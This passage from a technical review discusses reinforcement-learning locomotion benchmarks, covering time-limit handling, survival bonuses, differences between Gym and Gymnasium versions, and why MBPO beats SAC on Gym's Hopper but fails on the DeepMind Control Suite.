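Often a different algorithm would win. Two algorithms that match or beat SAC on Gym's Hopper earn no reward on the Control Suite's Hopper. Smaller choices, such as how the code handles the time limit or how large the survival bonus is, can also help one algorithm and hurt another.

### When time runs out

An algorithm that treats Gym's time limit like a fall learns that good strides sometimes lead to no further reward. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) studied how this harms PPO and proposed two remedies.

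A value function often learns from the target

r + γV(s′)

where r is the reward for the current step and V(s′) is the function's own estimate for the next state. After a fall, the target is just r. Suppose a hopper moves steadily at 2 m/s, so that r is 3, and γ is 0.99. Hopping forever is then worth 3/(1 − 0.99) = 300, and the target in mid-episode is 3 + 0.99 × 300 = 300. At the time limit, an algorithm that mistakes the stop for a fall uses a target of 3. The observation doesn't include the time, so the value function cannot tell the two cases apart and averages them. With a time limit every 1,000 steps, its estimate settles at about 273. With one every 300 steps, it settles at about 226.

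The problem grows as the agent improves, because more of its episodes reach the time limit. On Walker2d, standard PPO at first kept pace with a version that received the remaining time as an extra input, but later began to level off. Without discounting (γ = 1), standard PPO often performed far worse, and on Hopper it could learn to stay in place and collect the survival bonus.

If only the return within the time limit matters, the agent needs to know how much time remains. When Pardo and colleagues gave PPO this information on a 300-step Hopper, it learned to leap forwards just before the episode ended. The leap raises the return, but the hopper would fall if the episode continued.

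If the goal is to keep hopping indefinitely, the algorithm should use r + γV(s′) at the time limit as well. With this bootstrapping, PPO trained on episodes of a few hundred steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or more than two hours. It also clearly beat standard PPO on long runs of Hopper and Walker2d.

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes bootstrapping at time limits as standard practice for algorithms that learn from stored experience. But in 2020, *Learning to Locomote* reported that researchers often overlooked this choice or left it undocumented. A performance gap between two algorithms in older results may therefore come partly from how their code handled the time limit at step 1,000.

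### Bonuses, starting poses and reaction times

*Learning to Locomote* also varied the survival bonus. It trained TD3 with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step on a version of Walker2d built on Bullet, another physics engine, and tested every policy without the bonus. A bonus of 1 worked far better than the others. With no bonus the walker fell forwards, and with a bonus of 5 it balanced without taking a step.

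A simple calculation shows why a large bonus discourages walking. Suppose that standing still earns the bonus b per step, walking at 1 m/s earns b + 1, and an attempt to walk fails with probability p and then earns almost nothing. Walking is the better choice on average if

(1 − p)(b + 1) > b, or p < 1/(b + 1).

With b = 1, walking is worthwhile if fewer than half of the attempts fail, but with b = 5, fewer than one in six can fail, which is difficult to achieve early in training.

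The bonus can also favour one algorithm over another. Mania and colleagues removed it when they trained with random search, whereas TD3 could not discover a gait on the Bullet walker without it. These experiments used different simulators, so they aren't a direct comparison, but the size of the bonus could plausibly determine whether random search or TD3 performs better.

Starting poses matter more for some bodies than for others. The Bullet tasks normally start each joint within 0.1 radians of a fixed angle. *Learning to Locomote* widened this to a fraction of the joint's full range, and compared policies trained on the wider starts with policies trained on the default ones. The table shows the returns of both when tested from the wider starts.

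| Task | Share of joint range | Trained on wider starts | Trained on default starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 30% | 1,358 | 761 |
| Walker2d | 30% | 2,359 | 644 |
| Walker2d | 100% | 585 | 10 |
| HalfCheetah | 100% | 2,002 | 2,118 |

On HalfCheetah, the policies trained on default starts did slightly better even when tested from the wider ones. The paper's explanation is that a fallen cheetah is stable, so it soon settles into much the same position wherever it began. Walker2d has no similar way to even out differences between starts. Varying the starts would therefore make the benchmark much harder on Walker2d but barely change it on HalfCheetah.

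The same paper varied how long the body holds each torque before the policy chooses another. Learning went best with the shortest interval on Hopper and Walker2d, twice that on Ant, and three or four times that on Humanoid. Results on HalfCheetah were not very sensitive to the interval. TD3 made one update per decision, so longer intervals also meant fewer updates for the same amount of simulation, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

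Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* recommends 0.01 to 0.1 seconds per action for people who add their own robots. HalfCheetah uses 0.05 seconds, which is within this range, but Hopper and Walker2d use 0.008, just below it.

### Rewards that ignore posture

In HalfCheetah, a cheetah that slides on its back at 3 m/s gets the same reward as one that runs at 3 m/s with the same torques, so a researcher has to watch the motion to tell them apart. Two algorithms with equal scores may have found very different ways to move, and the return landscapes around those policies may have little in common.

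Hopper and Walker2d exclude most such postures through early termination, which creates the sudden jumps in return described earlier. *Stochastic Decision Horizons* offers a softer rule. Instead of ending the episode, it multiplies the weight of all future reward by

α = e^(−λc)

where c is the size of the violation and λ sets the strictness. Suppose c is the distance in centimetres by which a hopper's torso dips below its limit, and λ is 0.1. A dip of one millimetre then costs about 1 per cent of the future reward, whereas Gym's rule would take all of it.

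This form is meant to avoid discontinuities and keep the value function's targets stable. The paper used the rule on Safety Gymnasium, a collection of tasks with safety constraints, so its effect on standard Hopper's landscape is unknown.

### Six versions with the same names

Even within Gym and Gymnasium, the name "Walker2d" covers several versions. Farama Foundation gives their history:

| Version | Main changes |
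|---|---|
| v0 | First release, in 2016 |
| v1 | Corrected configuration errors and raised the time limit to 1,000 steps |
| v2 | Moved to a newer simulator interface, in 2018 |
| v3 | Let users change the reward and, slightly, the body |
| v4 | Moved to DeepMind's own interface and dropped those options |
| v5 | Corrected Walker2d's feet and the survival bonus, and accepted other robot models |

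The most important change for old scores is to the friction of Walker2d's feet. In v2, v3 and v4, the left foot had a friction coefficient of 1.9 and the right foot only 0.9. In v5 both have 1.9. According to the Farama Foundation, the right foot therefore slides less and needs more force to move. This changes the return landscape, so Walker2d scores from v4 and v5 are not comparable. An older algorithm has to be rerun in v5 before its score can go in a table with v5 results.

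The error in the survival bonus matters less for a finished policy. Before v5, Hopper and Walker2d gave the bonus even on steps when the body was outside its permitted posture. Under the default rules, the episode ends at the first such step, so the error adds at most 1 point to a return. But the maintainers report faster learning after the correction, so scores after a fixed amount of training may still differ between versions.

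Hopper scores from v2 to v5 are therefore roughly comparable if the agents trained for long enough. HalfCheetah scores should be the most comparable, since neither correction affects them. Scores from v0 are less comparable with later ones because the time limit has changed.

Individual episodes will not match across versions, even where averages do. The Farama Foundation warns that MuJoCo's behaviour changes slightly between releases because the order of its arithmetic changes. At the Lyapunov exponent of 0.05 per step given earlier, a rounding difference of 10⁻¹⁶ grows to 1 in about 740 steps, which is within an episode. Reproducing a landscape plot exactly therefore requires the same MuJoCo release as well as the same task version. Gymnasium keeps v4 for this purpose and gives v2 and v3 limited support, but no longer includes v0 or v1.

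### Two Hoppers and four algorithms

Switching suites is a much bigger change. Tassa and colleagues designed the Control Suite with a standardised structure and interpretable rewards, so that a return of 500 out of 1,000 means something similar on every task. Its Hopper has an extra joint in the torso, and a fallen hopper earns nothing for the rest of the episode. An untrained agent therefore spends most of its time with no reward to learn from.

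Voelcker and colleagues proposed a simple requirement for benchmarks: an algorithm that does well on one should also do well on others with a similar objective. They tested this on the two Hoppers with four algorithms, all of which their inventors had published with results on Gym:

- SAC learns only from real experience.
- MBPO (model-based policy optimisation) adds invented experience to SAC, using a learned model of the body.
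- ALM (aligned latent models) learns a compact description of the observations, together with a model and a policy that both use it.
- DIAYN ("diversity is all you need") learns a set of skills without any reward from the task.

The first three ran on 30 seeds each. The table includes the runs without early termination, which test whether termination explains the difference between the suites.

| | Gym | Gym without termination | Control Suite |
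|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | Solves the task | Similar return | Struggles |
| MBPO | As good as SAC or better | Struggles | No reward |
| ALM | As good as SAC or better | Similar return | No reward |

A reader would conclude from the Gym results that a learned model helps, but from the Control Suite results that it ruins SAC. The difference between some reward and none is too large for seed noise to explain, especially with 30 seeds.

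The middle column shows that termination cannot be the whole explanation, because ALM learned without it on Gym but failed on the Control Suite. For MBPO, termination may be a large part of the explanation. Algorithms with learned models can still succeed on the Control Suite's Hopper, where the newer TD-MPC2 does well.

One limitation is that the algorithms kept their inventors' settings, which were mostly ones that worked on Gym. Voelcker and colleagues tuned MBPO and ALM moderately, but this did not help. That makes bad settings a less likely explanation, though it does not rule out a design flaw that appears only on the Control Suite.

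### Skills that turned into poses

The fourth algorithm, DIAYN, changed in a way that would not be visible in a score. It rewards the agent for making its skills easy to tell apart. A second network, the discriminator, predicts from the states which skill produced them, and the agent gets a higher reward when the prediction is right. "Diversity Is All You Need" reported a variety of locomotion skills on Gym's Hopper.

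On the Control Suite, Voelcker and colleagues found that the algorithm learned a collection of static poses. They show eight of the 20 skills, and in almost all of those eight the hopper reached its final position within 50 to 100 steps and stayed there. This is consistent with the algorithm's reward, which favours skills the discriminator can recognise, because distinct poses are easy to recognise. In Gym, the episode ends if the hopper lies down in an unusual position, so it cannot hold most of these poses.

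Voelcker and colleagues conclude that early termination is part of why DIAYN works. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one run of their reimplementation, and the switch to the Control Suite also changed the body. Running DIAYN on Gym's Hopper without termination would better isolate the effect of termination.

### When invented experience stops an agent learning

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, asked whether MBPO's failure was specific to Hopper. They compared MBPO with SAC on six Gym tasks and 15 Control Suite tasks, with six seeds per task.

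The comparison is unusually clean because MBPO becomes SAC when its simulated experience is removed, and the two algorithms otherwise had the same settings. MBPO trains seven networks to predict the next state and the reward, then uses them to simulate what would happen next from states the agent has visited. By default, 95 per cent of the data in each training batch is simulated.

MBPO learned at least as well as SAC on all six Gym tasks. But on six of the 15 Control Suite tasks, including both hopper tasks, it never improved on an untrained policy. SAC, which uses no model-generated experience, improved on all six. ALM failed on the same six tasks, but learned well when trained without model-generated experience.

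The models were much less accurate in the second suite, even on the data they had trained on. Their percentage errors settled as follows:

- well below 25 per cent on all six Gym tasks
- above 25 per cent on the Control Suite's other failing tasks
- above 100 per cent on its hopper tasks

The researchers then varied the share of invented data. Return fell as the share rose, and on a task where a humanoid has to stand up, even a small share stopped progress.

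Model error was only part of the problem. When Barkley and Fridovich-Keil replaced the learned model with the simulator, so that every generated step was correct, MBPO began to learn on tasks where it had failed before. But it still learned no faster than SAC on three of the six tasks tested, and on the hopper it remained behind.

The suites differ in so many ways that it is hard to say which difference matters. Gym's hopper has more joint damping and motor inertia, but the two suites' walkers have the same values for both. SAC and MBPO swapped ranks on the walker too, so damping and motor inertia cannot fully explain the changes in ranking. Gym also uses smaller time steps and a more accurate integration method for the bodies in this comparison.

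Almost nobody had noticed the failures. MBPO had about 1,000 citations by late 2024, but Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found only two earlier studies that had tried it on the Control Suite. Long running times may be one reason. By their estimate, the main Control Suite comparison would have taken more than 100 days on one GPU with the original code. They wrote a faster version that took about four days.

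### A cause, and a repair that misses the hopper

In their 2024 paper, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil called the gap fundamental and reported that modern remedies could not close it. In *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025), they traced the failure to how MBPO trains its model and closed most of the gap with two small changes.

The first cause is a mismatch of scale. One network predicts both the change in the body's state and the reward. If a joint velocity typically changes by 5 per step and the reward by 0.1, missing those changes entirely gives a squared error of 25 for the velocity and 0.01 for the reward, so the velocity error counts 2,500 times as much in training. (MBPO's actual loss also includes an estimate of uncertainty, but the imbalance is similar.) On the standing humanoid, the model's predicted rewards clustered near zero, although the real ones were much higher.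 Since the model generated most of the training data, the value function learned to assign low values to everything the agent did.

The second cause is that MBPO predicts the change in state instead of the next state. This is common and often helps, because most quantities change little from one step to the next. On the standing humanoid, however, predicting the change made the model's predictions far more uncertain.

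The repair rescales the reward and the state separately before training, and predicts the next state directly. The repaired version beat SAC on five of the seven Control Suite tasks where MBPO had failed (the 2024 paper had counted six), and neither change was enough alone. It also kept MBPO's good results on the six Gym tasks. Much of the diagnosis is based on one task and one to three seeds, but the final comparison used six seeds per task, and the repair's success on other bodies supports the diagnosis.

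The two remaining failures were standing and hopping with the hopper. The Control Suite's hopper observations include the contact force on the foot, which changes abruptly when the foot lands. MBPO's model predicts bell curves, which fit such changes badly. Gym's Hopper observations include only positions and velocities. When Barkley and Fridovich-Keil removed the contact reading, the repaired MBPO matched SAC at standing. It still fell short of SAC at hopping, and the cause is unknown.

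### Are they simply different problems?

A defender of the original results could reply that MBPO really is better than SAC on Gym, and that the Control Suite's results don't contradict this. On this view, the two Hoppers are different problems because they have different bodies, observations, rewards and rules for ending an episode, and no theorem implies that the same algorithm must win on both.

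Voelcker and colleagues anticipate this reply and accept that the difference in results may not be surprising, but they argue that the reply ignores what benchmarks are for. Unlike an engineer who simulates a particular robot because they care about that robot, a researcher who reports a Hopper score uses Hopper as a stand-in for some wider class of problems. If a result does not carry over to another hopper with nearly the same goal, it is hard to say which class the first hopper represents. They contrast this with the image collection ImageNet, where the ranking of classifiers stayed the same when other researchers collected new test images.

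The reply is a valid defence of the narrow claim that MBPO beats SAC on Gym's tasks, but it abandons the broader claim that MBPO is a better algorithm for continuous control, which most readers care about more. Rankings of other algorithms also depend on the benchmark. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil cite MR.Q, a 2025 method that performed best overall across continuous control benchmarks but lost to the older TD7 on Gym.

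The repair also shows that an apparent difference between problems can come from an ordinary design mistake. Rescaling the model's outputs made learning possible on the humanoid without hurting performance on Gym, so MBPO's original design had a weakness that didn't matter on Gym's tasks. The hopper's contact sensor is closer to a real difference between problems, because a model that handles sudden jumps in sensor readings may need a different structure.

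### Measuring what a task tests

Researchers could predict such reversals better if they could measure what each task demands. Voelcker and colleagues argue that the field needs quantities it can compute on any benchmark, not just labels such as "legged robot". They cite as progress the effective horizon, which Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan introduced in 2023. This is roughly the number of steps an agent must look ahead to find the best next action if it judges what comes afterwards by acting at random. When it is short, random exploration gives useful guidance.

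Applying it to locomotion isn't straightforward, because looking ahead means trying every sequence of actions, and torques are continuous. Even if each of Hopper's three joints could only use full torque in either direction, there would be 2³ = 8 actions per step, and looking ten steps (0.08 seconds) ahead would mean trying about a billion sequences.

Policy information capacity, which Furuta and colleagues proposed in 2021, suits these tasks better. It draws policies with random parameters θ and measures how much the return R reveals about which policy produced it:

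capacity = H(R) − average over θ of H(R|θ)

H is the entropy of the returns, not of the actions. If half of the random policies always earn 100 and the other half always earn 1,000, the capacity is 1 bit. If every policy earns 100 or 1,000 at random, the capacity is zero, because the parameters do not affect the returns. The capacity describes the return landscape as a whole, and it depends on the network and on how the experimenter draws the parameters. Measuring it would not have revealed MBPO's weakness, which involved the scale of the rewards rather than how they depend on the policy.

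Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) doubt that more benchmarking can settle such questions. *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research* argues that rigorous comparisons often require too much computation, and that researchers should also run experiments designed to explain how an algorithm behaves. The work on MBPO supports this argument. The comparison on 15 tasks was needed to reveal the problem, but researchers found its cause by changing one part of the model at a time.

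### Which suites newer papers use

The Farama Foundation, which maintains the Gym tasks, now recommends looking beyond their standard bodies. It describes these as unrealistic models from around 2012 and writes that algorithms such as TD3 and SAC can solve even the most complex of the tasks. Version 5 can load models of real robots, including the four-legged ANYmal and Go1. The foundation suggests starting from Ant for four-legged robots, Humanoid for two-legged ones and Swimmer for crawlers, but doesn't suggest Hopper, Walker2d or HalfCheetah for any of them.

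Papers from 2025 and 2026 have extended the older tasks. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil report results on both Gym and the Control Suite, which is the easiest way to catch a failure like MBPO's. *Stochastic Decision Horizons* combines Safety Gymnasium with Hyfydy, a simulator of muscle-driven bodies. Robotics researchers can train thousands of simulated copies of Unitree's G1, a commercial humanoid robot, on a single GPU.

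Even with a more realistic body, the task's settings still need to be varied. A humanoid task has a time limit, a reward formula and a rule for falls, and an algorithm can depend on any of them, as DIAYN depended on Hopper's termination rule. Changing these settings one at a time on a single body would reveal such dependence more directly than adding another robot.
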